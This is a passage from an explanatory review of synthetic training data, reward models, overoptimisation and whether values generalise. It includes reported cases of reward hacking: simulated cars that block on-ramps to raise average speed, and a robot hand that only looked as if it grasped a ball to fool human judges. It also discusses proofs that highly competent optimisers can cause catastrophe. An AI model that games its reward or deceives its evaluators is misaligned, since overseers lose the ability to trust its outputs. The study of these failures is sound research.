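The absence of rare cases is a particular problem when synthetic data stand in for people. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua tried to use synthetic data to train a user simulator, a model that predicts how particular people will respond. In one experiment, they trained one model on 10,000 AI-written responses and another on about 10,000 real ones, using the same reinforcement learning algorithm and computing power. Each model was rewarded according to how close its response was in meaning to the recorded one. The reward rose steadily on the synthetic data but barely moved on the real data.

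They then measured how predictable each kind of response was to a separate language model, Qwen3-8B. Text from another company's model, GPT-4o-mini, was about as predictable to Qwen as Qwen's own. Human responses were less predictable and varied much more. In response to a Reddit post about whether politics and social media ruin people's lives, the AI-written comments gave much the same few reasons for agreeing or disagreeing. Real users mocked the post, or pointed out that ignoring politics is a privilege many people don't have.

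Wu and Khatua conclude that gains on synthetic data may not transfer to real users. Their experiment makes this plausible but doesn't test it directly, because each reward curve shows a model's progress on its own training data, and they don't report how well the model trained on synthetic responses predicted real ones. The curves do show that a rising reward on synthetic responses is poor evidence of progress with people, because the synthetic task was much easier.

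The Stanford group then switched to real data, which also proved hard. In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) collected 216,000 public responses from 26,000 people and trained a model to infer a person's beliefs, emotions and stance before writing a response. An AI judge scored how well the response's key points matched what the real person had written. Training raised the average score from 9.5 to 13.2 out of 100. When 111 volunteers compared the model's responses with their own, 56% called them mostly similar or nearly identical, so the judge may have been stricter than people. Even so, a developer who fills a training world with AI-written customers is probably training the assistant on a much narrower range of people than it will meet.

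### Why mathematics and code are easier

There is a general argument that synthetic data can't teach a model anything new. Wang (2025), in *Lecture 10 Data Poisoning (Part 2) and Model Collapse*, states it using the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. If a generator learned from real data and produces synthetic data without any other input, then

I(world; synthetic data) ≤ I(world; real data),

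where I measures how much the data reveal about the world. Processing can lose information about the world but can't add any. Wang replies that today's training methods are far from extracting everything the real data contain. Synthetic data can present the same information in a form that those methods learn from more efficiently, which would explain why rewritten web pages help.

In mathematics and programming, the inequality's assumption often fails, because a checker adds information that the generator didn't have. Suppose a model solves a type of problem only 5% of the time. If it makes 64 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. A program can compare each answer with a known result, or run the code against tests, and keep only the attempts that pass. The next model then trains on solutions that are much more likely to be correct than the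 first model's typical attempt.

Synthetic problems in math and programming are also closer to real ones. An equation invented by an AI obeys the same algebra as one written by an engineer, and a program runs the same way whoever wrote the exercise. The choice of problems can still differ. Exercises tend to be short and clearly stated, while real software work often involves old code and a client who isn't sure what they want. Checkers also miss some errors, since a wrong argument can lead to the right number and a faulty program can pass an incomplete set of tests.

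A physics simulator can also check training data, but its checks are only as good as its physics and the criteria its designers chose. Yang and colleagues kept only demonstrations in which the simulated robot completed its task without falling or hitting anything it shouldn't. For comparison, they had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra generate demonstrations for two of the three tasks and filtered them by the same criteria. A model trained on 100 of Astra's filtered demonstrations per task succeeded in only 4 of 40 real trials, against 17 of 40 for a model trained on the same amount of data from the team's own method. Both sets of demonstrations had passed the check, so it clearly missed something that matters on a real robot.

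### Where transfer has held and where it has failed

Skills have transferred best when the training data covered the situations that came up in use, and whether the data were real seems to matter less. In a smaller experiment, Yang and colleagues trained one model on simulated demonstrations with a banana on the upper part of a table, and another on real demonstrations with it on the lower part. Each model failed all five trials in the region missing from its training data. In a larger experiment, the team changed the robot's starting point, moved the objects, and swapped in different ones. A model trained on simulated versions of these changes succeeded in 69% of trials, compared with 23% for one trained on real demonstrations of the original layout.

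Coverage is hard to achieve when the world is difficult to describe. Xue and colleagues, whose humanoid did so well with its two tables, doubt that simulation alone will produce a general household robot soon. Engineers can simulate substances such as noodles and cut garlic, but each needs careful tuning, and somebody has to build a simulation of every chore and write a reward for it. They say that for a particular task, recording a skilled human operator for a few days can often work better than spending months on a simulator. They also point out that designers can't simulate what they haven't thought of, such as a pet getting in the way.

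Successful projects have also tended to keep some link to reality, such as a calibrated simulator, a scan of the actual room, a base model trained on real images, or original web pages in the mixture. The plans to train a model entirely on synthetic data would deliberately remove several of these links, and none of the experiments above tested a model without any of them.

Developers also need real trials to check whether skills have transferred. When Yang and colleagues tested two of their models in simulation and on a real robot, the one trained on simulated data did better in simulation (39% against 31%) but slightly worse on the robot (7 successes in 20 trials against 8). With so few real trials, the reversal may be chance, but it is a reason not to choose between similar models by their simulated scores.

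Software can check whether the refund assistant found the right order and paid the right amount, and those skills should transfer if the real shop's tools and policy match the simulated ones. But no similar check exists for how an angry or confused customer will respond, so the developer would need records of real conversations to know whether the invented customers were varied enough.

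## How closely does a reward model match what people want when an AI supplies the judgements?

A reward model can score qualities that software can't check, such as the tone of a reply to an angry customer. Its scores depend on the comparisons it learned from. This also matters for Noosphere89's plan, which uses a reward model to select the data about values.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the probability that a judge prefers answer a to answer b is

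P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

This is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three gives 95%. Adding ten to every score leaves these percentages unchanged because the differences stay the same.

Training adjusts the model to make the judges' recorded choices more probable. As Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set out, the loss for one comparison is

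loss = log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen))),

which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's choice.

Suppose the reward model scores the honest reply to the customer whose boots have split at 0.5 and the overnight promise at 1.5, and a judge picks the honest reply. The model gave that choice a probability of only 27%, so the loss is 1.31. Training moves each score in proportion to the probability the model gave the other reply, 0.73. With a step size of 0.5, the honest reply's score rises by 0.37 to 0.87, and the other falls by the same amount to 1.13. The probability of the judge's choice is now 43%, and the loss is 0.84. If the model had already given that choice 95%, each score would have moved by only 0.025.

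Real training adjusts scores by changing the network's weights, so changing one answer's score also changes the scores of similar answers. If the honest replies in the data happen to be longer, the model may learn to reward length.

When judges disagree, training adjusts the gap between two answers' scores until the split the formula predicts matches the judges' actual split. If 70% of judgements favour one answer, the gap ends up at ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and if 90% do, at about 2.2. The gap therefore reflects how consistently judges choose one answer over the other, which may have little to do with how much the choice matters.

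### Measuring the match

The usual measure is pairwise agreement, the share of new comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer that people chose. Random guessing gets 50%, so a reward model with 70% agreement is only 20 percentage points above chance.

Agreement is easier to interpret as a correlation. Suppose that the reward model's scores and the value people place on answers are jointly normal (both follow bell curves, as does any weighted sum of the two) with correlation ρ. For two answers picked at random, the difference in score and the difference in value also have correlation ρ. After rescaling, these differences behave like the positions of one random point along two axes separated by an angle θ, where cos θ = ρ. The differences have opposite signs for a fraction θ/π of the directions in which the point can lie. This gives

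agreement = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

Agreement of 70% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.59, which accounts for only about 35% of the variation in what people value. Agreement of 90% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95. The conversion is rough because benchmark designers often choose pairs deliberately instead of at random.

People often disagree with each other too. In *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), two of the authors labelled the same 50 pairs of answers for each of two tasks. They agreed on 80% of pairs for helpfulness and 60% for summaries, with a margin of error above ten points in each case. Anthropic reported 63% agreement for its 2022 helpfulness data. An AI judge agreed with the two authors on 72% and 76% of the helpfulness pairs, and on 78% and 66% of the summary pairs, roughly as often as they agreed with each other.

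Disagreement between people limits what researchers can measure. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and each person independently finds it with probability h. Two people then agree with probability h² + (1 − h)². If they agree 63% of the time, h is about 0.76, so even a perfect reward model would match one person's labels only 76% of the time. A reward model could score higher on such data only by predicting the judges' mistakes, so a higher score would be a bad sign.

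### Replacing human judges

AI judges became an established alternative with Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022. People write a list of principles, for example that an answer shouldn't encourage violence, and the AI decides how they apply to each case. As Lambert describes it, a model first uses the principles to criticise and revise its own answers, and developers train it on the revised versions. A model then reads pairs of answers together with a principle and picks the better answer in each pair. These choices replace human judgements in training the reward model, which is why Anthropic called the approach reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

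Some early studies concluded that AI judgements could completely replace human ones, though mostly for chat. Lambert reports that later work favours sending the hard comparisons to people and the rest to an AI.

Banerjee and colleagues compared human-labelled and synthetic data on equal budgets. They estimated that a human-labelled example costs $1.30 and a synthetic one about a cent, so $1,000 buys 769 human examples or about 98,000 synthetic ones. They trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each kind and had an AI judge compare the models' outputs with reference answers. At every budget from $100 to $1,000, the synthetic data did at least as well as any of the human datasets.

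However, most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending. Human data overtook the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but only at a budget of $13,000, and it never did so on summaries. Splitting $13,000 between the two sources didn't help. One model trained on such mixtures beat the reference summaries 52 to 56% of the time, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone.

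These results are good evidence about cost but weaker evidence about whether people or AIs judge better. An AI wrote the synthetic conversations and answers as well as judging them, so the two kinds of data differed in more than their labels. The models also learned directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Finally, an AI judge decided which models were best, and it may have favoured those trained on another AI's judgements.

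*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating the effect of the judges. It started with one reward model and added comparisons from the same pool, checked in different ways. Filtering by AI judges raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human checking raised it by 2.3. When the AI judges were shown similar examples that people had already labelled, the score was 0.9 points higher than with AI filtering alone.

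They also varied how the people worked:

| What the human judges had | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 0.4 points |
| The above, plus notes on the task and on what a good answer needs | 1.1 points |
| The above, plus search engines, AI assistants and a strict procedure | 3.2 points |

So a human judge with little information added almost as little as an AI. Most of the gain came from letting people check things. A judge who can look up the shop's refund history, for example, is more likely to choose the reply that the customer would truly prefer. (Liu and colleagues were testing their own product, and these experiments cover only one round of an eight-round process.)

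Their final training set contained 26 million comparisons. People carefully labelled a small part, and AI judges and reward models guided by those labels sorted the rest. Banerjee and colleagues simply trained on both kinds of data together. This difference may explain why mixing helped in one project but not the other.

A third option is to learn from the reactions of real users. *WildReward* (2026) reports that reward models trained on ordinary conversations, without labelled pairs, match or beat conventional ones. This could be useful for a refund assistant, since customers complain about long, wrong answers. But a customer may thank the assistant for a promise and only find out ten days later that it was false.

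### What the benchmarks measure

The first widely used test was *RewardBench* (2024), in which a reward model must score a better answer above a worse one in chat, safety and reasoning. Leading models soon scored above 90%, and the scores stopped being informative. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results when developers used them in training. It introduced another benchmark, PPE, part of which measures agreement with real people's choices.

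Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to be harder than the original RewardBench. It has 1,865 cases, most of which require picking the one good answer out of four, so guessing gets 25% on those. Some cases test whether the answer follows an exact instruction, such as avoiding the letter u. Others have several equally good answers, which the reward model should score about the same. In mid-2025 the best model scored 84.1% overall, with 98.4% on recognising on-topic answers but only 66.3% on exact instructions. Researchers were still using the benchmark in 2026, for example in *Beyond Rubrics*.

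But RewardBench 2 mostly tests correctness, and a model can do well on it without agreeing with people especially often. Liu and colleagues ran many models on all three benchmarks. The last column below shows their figures for human choices after the arcsine conversion.

| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Human choices (PPE) | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 95.0% | 72.5% | 62.4% | 0.38 |
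| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1% | 76.5% | 64.2% | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 86.7% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 0.53 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.4% | 84.1% | 77.3% | 0.76 |

GPT-4o scored lower than the first two reward models on both correctness tests, but its judgements matched people's more often. The Skywork model scored highest on every measure despite being much smaller than the 70-billion-parameter model, which suggests that carefully prepared data can matter more than model size.

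More recent figures also vary widely. In *DualEval* (2026), a public reward model predicted which answer people had chosen in 57% of coding comparisons and 71% of mathematics comparisons, while a proprietary one did so in 74% and 88%. These comparisons exclude ties, which makes them easier. Generative reward models, which write out an assessment instead of only producing a number, seem likely to bring further improvement. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that ordinary reward models gained little from growing to 70 billion parameters, whereas generative ones improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion.

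### Do biases wash out with more data?

Noosphere89 argued in the LessWrong thread that the people ranking data are less biased than critics think, because many biases cancel out as data accumulates. Something similar does happen with random mistakes. A network learning to read handwritten digits can do well with twenty wrong labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is slightly more common than any particular wrong one.

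That works because the labelling errors are random. Suppose the honest reply to the customer is one point better than the overnight promise, and each judge's impression of that difference varies randomly with a standard deviation of three points. A single judge picks the honest reply 63% of the time. Averaging the impressions of 100 judges reduces the random error to 0.3 points, and the average favours the honest reply more than 99.9% of the time. But Yudkowsky objects in *AGI Ruin* that human judges make regular, predictable errors.

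If all the judges also give warm replies a bonus of 1.5 points, the promise seems half a point better than the honest reply on average. A single judge still picks the honest reply 43% of the time, but the average of 100 judges favours it only 5% of the time, because averaging reduces the random error that sometimes led a single judge to the right answer. Noosphere89's claim therefore holds for random error but not for any bias that the judges share.

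Banerjee and colleagues had one AI model judge each synthetic pair 32 times and kept the majority verdict. On helpfulness, about 92% of the votes agreed with that verdict. The model was therefore consistent, but it could have been consistently wrong. Using several judges helps more when their biases differ. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, found that three AI judges matched the human consensus 77% of the time when they were unanimous and 58% when they were split. In this small sample, unanimity was a useful but imperfect sign that the judges' verdict matched what people had agreed on.

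Researchers have directly measured reward models' biases about length and formatting. RM-Bench, another reward-model test, presents right and wrong answers in plainer or more elaborate styles. Liu and colleagues report that one 27-billion-parameter reward model chose correctly 89% of the time when the right answer had the more elaborate style, 72% when the styles matched, and 42%, which is worse than chance, when the wrong answer was more elaborate. Their own 8-billion-parameter model scored 97%, 95% and 87%. Better-chosen data can evidently reduce a bias a lot, but adding more data from the same judges wouldn't have reduced it.

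AI judges also tend to prefer their own answers to those of other models, according to research that Lambert cites. If the same model writes the answers and judges them, the reward model may learn to treat that model's style as a sign of quality. Researchers can check for this by having people judge the same pairs. The grammar researchers worried that their AI judges would be too fond of rewriting sentences, but people preferred the rewrites more often than the AI judges did (83% against 67%, on a handful of pairs). A good benchmark score doesn't rule out other biases either. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested highly ranked reward models for social bias and found that the better models were not always less biased.

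Human judges have shared biases too. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for annotators who gave inconsistent ratings in two public datasets. Leaving them out reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases and moved average ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Random inconsistency should hardly affect the averages, so this is strong evidence that the errors don't cancel out. It doesn't show that the remaining annotators were right, because removing people may also remove a point of view.

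### What a single score leaves out

Suppose 60% of judgements favour a short reply to an angry customer and 40% favour a long apology. Everyone might be unsure and pick the short reply six times in ten, or 60% of people might always want the short reply and the rest always want the apology. The Bradley-Terry gap between the two replies' scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in both cases. In the second case, a good assistant would find out which reply the customer wanted, but the scores don't show that people's preferences differ.

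The score also ignores how strongly people feel. If 51% slightly prefer the first answer to the second and the other 49% find the first deeply offensive, the first still gets the higher score. If people on the whole prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, no set of scores can reproduce all three preferences. The RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists such cycles among the known problems with preference data, along with judgements that shift over time or depend on how someone frames the question.

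Sometimes people may have no preference for a reward model to match. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no settled opinion. Other people agree on a label but mean different things by it, so "helpful" may mean informative to one judge and comforting to another. Developers often discard comparisons on which judges disagree, which removes both confused answers and real conflicts of values.

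Giving each person a separate score would solve part of this problem. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict what a particular user wants. The best model it tested, Google's Gemini-3-Flash, scored below 76% in every subject area, and larger reward models weren't consistently better. Even with perfect personal scores, the developer would still have to decide what the assistant should do when the customer wants an exception and the shop wants its policy enforced.

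## Why can a reward model that agrees with people still lead a system astray?

Developers measure a reward model's agreement with people by averaging over ordinary answers. They then use the model to find or produce the answers it scores highest. Those answers are far from ordinary, so a good average is weak evidence that people would agree with the model about them. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

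### Picking the best of n answers

The simplest way to apply optimisation pressure is best-of-n sampling. The refund assistant writes n replies to the same customer, the reward model scores them all, and the shop sends the one with the highest score.

Let U be a reply's proxy score and V its true value, both measured in standard deviations from the average. If they are jointly normal with correlation ρ, then

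V = ρU + √(1 − ρ²) W,

where W is the part of the reply's value that the score doesn't capture. W is independent of U, so picking the highest U doesn't favour high or low values of W, and W averages zero in the chosen reply. This gives

expected V of the chosen reply = ρ × (expected maximum of n standard normal values).

The expected maximum is about 2.5 for n = 100 and 3.2 for n = 1,000. At a correlation of 0.8, which corresponds to about 80% agreement on pairs, the true value of the chosen reply is therefore about 2.0 for n = 100 and 2.6 for n = 1,000. The proxy overstates the improvement by more as n grows, but increasing n always raises the expected true value. If all errors were like this, a developer could keep increasing n and still get better replies, though the improvement would be smaller than the proxy scores suggested.

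### Rare but enormous errors

A very different pattern of errors can produce the same correlation. Suppose the score equals the true value for 999 replies in 1,000, and in the remaining one a quirk of wording adds a bonus unrelated to quality. The bonus is at least 14 points, and it is eight times as likely to exceed any given size as to exceed twice that size. The correlation is still about 0.8.

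| Replies to choose from | True value of the chosen reply, normal errors | True value, rare enormous errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 0.1 |

A batch of 100 replies has a 90% chance of containing no bonus, in which case the reward model picks the truly best reply. That chance falls to 37% for a batch of 1,000 and almost zero for a batch of 10,000. When a batch does contain a bonus, any reply with one beats every reply without one, so the shop sends a reply of roughly average quality. This reward model would rank about 99.9% of ordinary pairs correctly, compared with 80% for the one with normal errors, but it's the worse choice for batches of more than about 220 replies.

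Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Both of their results assume that errors are independent of true value. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than true value, selecting for ever higher scores eventually yields answers no better than average. If the errors are light-tailed enough and true value has no upper limit, selection keeps improving the answers indefinitely.

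Developers usually try to contain reward-model errors by penalizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's answers have moved from the original model's. It averages, over the trained model's answers, the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become. This penalty can fail completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. The trained model can give an answer with an enormous score x in about one case in x, which raises its average score by the same amount however large x is, while the divergence shrinks towards zero as x grows.

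To see whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of texts with two open models and searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, so the models' errors are probably light-tailed. The models were small and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, but heavy tails don't seem to be the usual reason reward models lead systems astray.

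However, light tails are reassuring only if the errors are unrelated to quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that is exact for very good and very bad answers, but has random errors with a standard deviation of 2 for answers within one standard deviation of average. The errors average to zero at every level of quality, so the proxy is unbiased. But only about one draw in a billion is an excellent answer that scores above 6, while about one in 800 is a mediocre answer that scores that high because of a lucky error, so the winner is almost always mediocre however hard a developer selects.

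### When training moves the answers

Best-of-n can only choose among answers the original model would already produce. Reinforcement learning can make the model produce answers it almost never gave before, and nobody has measured the correlation on those answers.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking as optimising a proxy that correlates with true reward under some base behaviour, but ending up with worse true reward than that behaviour produced. In one example, a few autonomous cars in a traffic simulator are meant to improve the flow among human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy because, in ordinary driving, faster traffic means shorter commutes. The trained cars learned to block the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway sped up, but the cars on the ramps stood still, and total commuting time was about 25 times worse than under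 the base behaviour.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much true reward improves. With both gains in standard deviations and correlation r,

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

Here χ² (chi-squared) is another measure of how far behaviour has moved. It grows much faster than KL divergence when the model starts doing things that were very rare before. For best-of-n, χ² is n²/(2n − 1) − 1. With normal proxy scores and a correlation of 0.8, the bound guarantees some improvement only up to about 21 replies. At n = 100, it guarantees only that true value falls by no more than about 2.1 standard deviations, whereas true value rises by 2.0 if it and the proxy are jointly normal. The correlation alone is therefore a poor guide to how true value will change.

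In their language-model experiment, the original model had an average true reward of 16.4. Training on the proxy without any penalty cut this to 9.2, a KL penalty raised it to 16.8, and a χ² penalty to 16.9. Staying close to the original model prevented the damage, but it also left little improvement. (A larger reward model supplied the "true" reward.)

Penalising single actions may work less well for agents that take many steps. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy gave only slightly less insulin at each step, but patients' glucose eventually moved far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise changes in the situations the agent reaches as well as in its actions. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead train against the worst proxy that fits a given correlation and report better worst-case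 results.

### The gold reward model experiment

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the classic measurements of over-optimisation in language models. Buying enough human judgements would have been far too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its "gold" score as the true value of an answer. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, optimised a GPT-3-series model against each, and tracked the gold score.

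The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the results:

- Best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

α describes the early gain and β how quickly further optimisation erodes it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting point at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting point about 2.7 times further out. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

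Larger reward models had a smaller β. Training on more comparisons also helped, and reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. In this setup, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

The best-of-n calculation shows that independent normal errors can't produce such a fall. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute it to answers moving outside the range on which the reward model was trained. For example, a reward model that has learned to favour length may keep rewarding longer answers well after the extra length has stopped helping. Kwa and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion. Because the reward models they tested seem light-tailed, they suspect that the answers with the largest errors also tend to have features that people dislike.

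With a gold model, the researchers could score huge numbers of answers and know the "true" value of each. Their experiment shows that a reward model can diverge from its teacher even when the teacher is perfectly consistent and the data contain no labelling mistakes. But the experiment can't measure the difference between what human judges choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. The judges' labels would have been wrong in that case, and a gold model trained on such labels would repeat the mistake.

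The gold model may also be wrong about strange answers. Laidlaw and colleagues found that their stand-in for true reward could be hacked under enough optimization pressure. The proxy and the gold model may share errors, since both are language models trained in similar ways, and these wouldn't show up as a gap between their scores. The shape of the curves is therefore more trustworthy than their estimate of exactly when people would have seen answers get worse.

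### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of more comparisons, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026). They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 pairs, then trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those pairs. For each reward model, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192.

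In their theory, true values are normal with standard deviation σ, and M comparisons and a KL budget K limit the achievable gain to

σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. A developer should therefore let the KL budget grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget wastes what the data could teach, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

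The measured peaks rose roughly with √(ln M). This fitted far better than growth in proportion to M or √M, though for the smallest reward model it was indistinguishable from growth with ln M. If the fitted pattern continued, going from 300,000 to 150 million comparisons would bring only about three-quarters of the gain from going from 600 to 300,000. The pattern still held, though slightly less closely, when the researchers randomised labels so that a third flipped. They haven't tested it with human preferences or by training the model that gives the answers.

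Methods that train a model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true value.

All these experiments involve modest models and recoverable failures. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study much more capable systems and prove that, under certain conditions, pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes leads to catastrophe because the system is extraordinarily competent. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions, and limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount gives valuable results. This supports Yudkowsky's worry that an objective may look fine in a weak system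 and fail in a strong one, although how much it does so depends on how well the conditions describe real systems.

### What else makes a reward model a good teacher

A reward model can also rank answers perfectly and still train a model poorly, if it gives nearly the same score to all the answers that the model is likely to produce. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that low variance in these scores makes training slow, however accurate the ranking is.

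They tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter model with several reward models, again with another reward model as the ground truth. One had a perfect ranking but compressed scores. After one pass through the training prompts, the improvement in true reward had these correlations with the properties of the reward models:

| Property of the reward model | Correlation with improvement |
|---|---|
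| Variance of its scores | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the trained model's own answers | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on answers from a standard dataset | −0.51 |
| Variance and accuracy combined | 0.94 |

The negative figures come from only a handful of reward models, and the deliberately compressed one had perfect accuracy, so they don't mean that accuracy is harmful. Early in training, some imperfect reward models worked better than the ground truth because their scores were more spread out. With longer training, their errors outweighed this advantage, and true reward levelled off sooner or could fall.

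Reward models that were accurate on the standard dataset but less accurate on the trained model's own answers trained it poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. This matters for synthetic comparisons because developers often take the answers being compared from other models. A reward model's scores can also be well spread for one model's answers and nearly flat for another's, so no single benchmark ranking can identify the best reward model for every project. But best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model that ranks answers perfectly is always best there.

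### The argument over gaps

The same problem came up in more general terms in the LessWrong discussion of September 2024. Yudkowsky had pointed out that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people don't pursue that goal. Noosphere89 replied that developers have a big advantage over evolution because they can make rewards dense. They can reward individual actions and choose the training data, whereas evolution's feedback came mostly through survival and reproduction.

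A commenter thought this comparison conflated two processes. Evolution is more like the whole field of machine-learning research, and a training run is more like one person's lifetime of learning from pleasure and pain. People's values differ both from what would maximise their lifetime reward and from what would maximise their number of descendants. The commenter expected an AI's values to differ in the same way from what scores best in training and from what its designers intended.

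Noosphere89 thought that the gap between an AI's values and its designers' intentions would be far smaller than in the human case. Noosphere89 also thought that the gap between its values and what scores well in training wouldn't be very large, because developers can learn robust reward functions from data on human values. The commenter was unsure that the density of feedback made so much difference. Evolution's feedback takes perhaps 50 years and a developer's design cycle about five months, a hundredfold difference, but an AI may do more thinking in those five months than a person does in a lifetime. Noosphere89 answered that evolution needs thousands of years to change a trait noticeably, so the difference is at least ten-thousandfold.

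Experiments on over-optimisation suggest that the frequency of rewards isn't the main issue, since Gao and colleagues' reward models scored every answer and the gold score still fell. More frequent rewards help a system learn faster, but it also learns the reward's errors faster. An occasional reward from a reliable check, such as whether a proof is valid, may be safer than constant rewards from a flawed judge. Learning the reward from more data helps, but Aouad and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit grows very slowly.

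Noosphere89's point about control is stronger. Developers, unlike evolution, can notice when a model's outputs no longer resemble those the reward model was trained on, collect comparisons of the new outputs and retrain the reward model. If α and β stay the same, Gao and colleagues' formula implies that splitting a training run of length d into k stages, with the reward model retrained between them, adds βd ln k to the final gold score. But new comparisons from the same judges don't correct errors that those judges share.

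Noosphere89's own plan also applies much less optimisation pressure than reinforcement learning, because it uses the reward model to select training data. Suppose a developer keeps the best-scoring tenth of a dataset. With normally distributed errors and a correlation of 0.8, the selected examples have an average true value 1.4 standard deviations above the original average. With the rare enormous errors, only about 1% of the selected examples have a false bonus, whereas best-of-1,000 picks such an example 63% of the time. The plan is therefore fairly safe from over-optimisation, as long as later training doesn't optimise much harder against the same reward model.

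These experiments compare proxy scores with some stand-in for true value, which gives evidence about the gap between the reward and the designers' intentions but doesn't measure what a model values. A refund assistant that scores well might care about customers, about pleasing whoever is typing, or about the score itself, and it could write the same replies in the training shop in all three cases. It is also only desirable for a model's values to closely match what scores well if the score is right. Where the reward model favours false promises, the designers would be better off with an assistant that had learned to be honest and passed up the extra reward.

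## Do values taught through synthetic documents last in real use?

Developers might get an honest assistant despite a flawed reward model if they first teach the assistant honesty through synthetic documents. That honesty would have to last when the reward starts to favour false promises, and carry over to situations the documents never describe.

### Does alignment generalise further than capabilities?

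Millidge expects values to carry over to new situations more readily than skills do. In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), he argues that judging an outcome is usually easier than achieving it, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. He adds that young children know what they want long before they can get it. Developers can often make a reward model by adding a small scoring component to a large language model, which suggests that the language model has already learned most of what judging requires. People write about values constantly, so a model learns them from ordinary text with almost no extra effort.

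He also thinks uncertainty is easier to handle when judging than when acting. A system that isn't sure whether an outcome is good can treat it as bad and will usually do fine, whereas acting well under uncertainty takes much more skill. But this only works if the system can detect its own uncertainty, and a reward model that has learned to favour long answers scores them highly without any sign of doubt. Judging can also be harder than acting, since writing a program is often easier than showing that nobody can hack it.

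In the LessWrong thread, Noosphere89 took up Millidge's arguments, saying that it is easier to build an AI that adopts human values and keeps to them in new situations than to build one that can invent nanotechnology or automate AI research. A commenter replied that people on the other side already expect advanced AI to understand human values very well, but don't expect it to care about them. The commenter granted that GPT-4 had a good grasp of honesty and niceness, and thought the difficulty was to build a powerful agent whose goals are those concepts and nothing else. Millidge's essay leaves this problem open, since he says he doesn't fully understand how developers would instil values in an agent.

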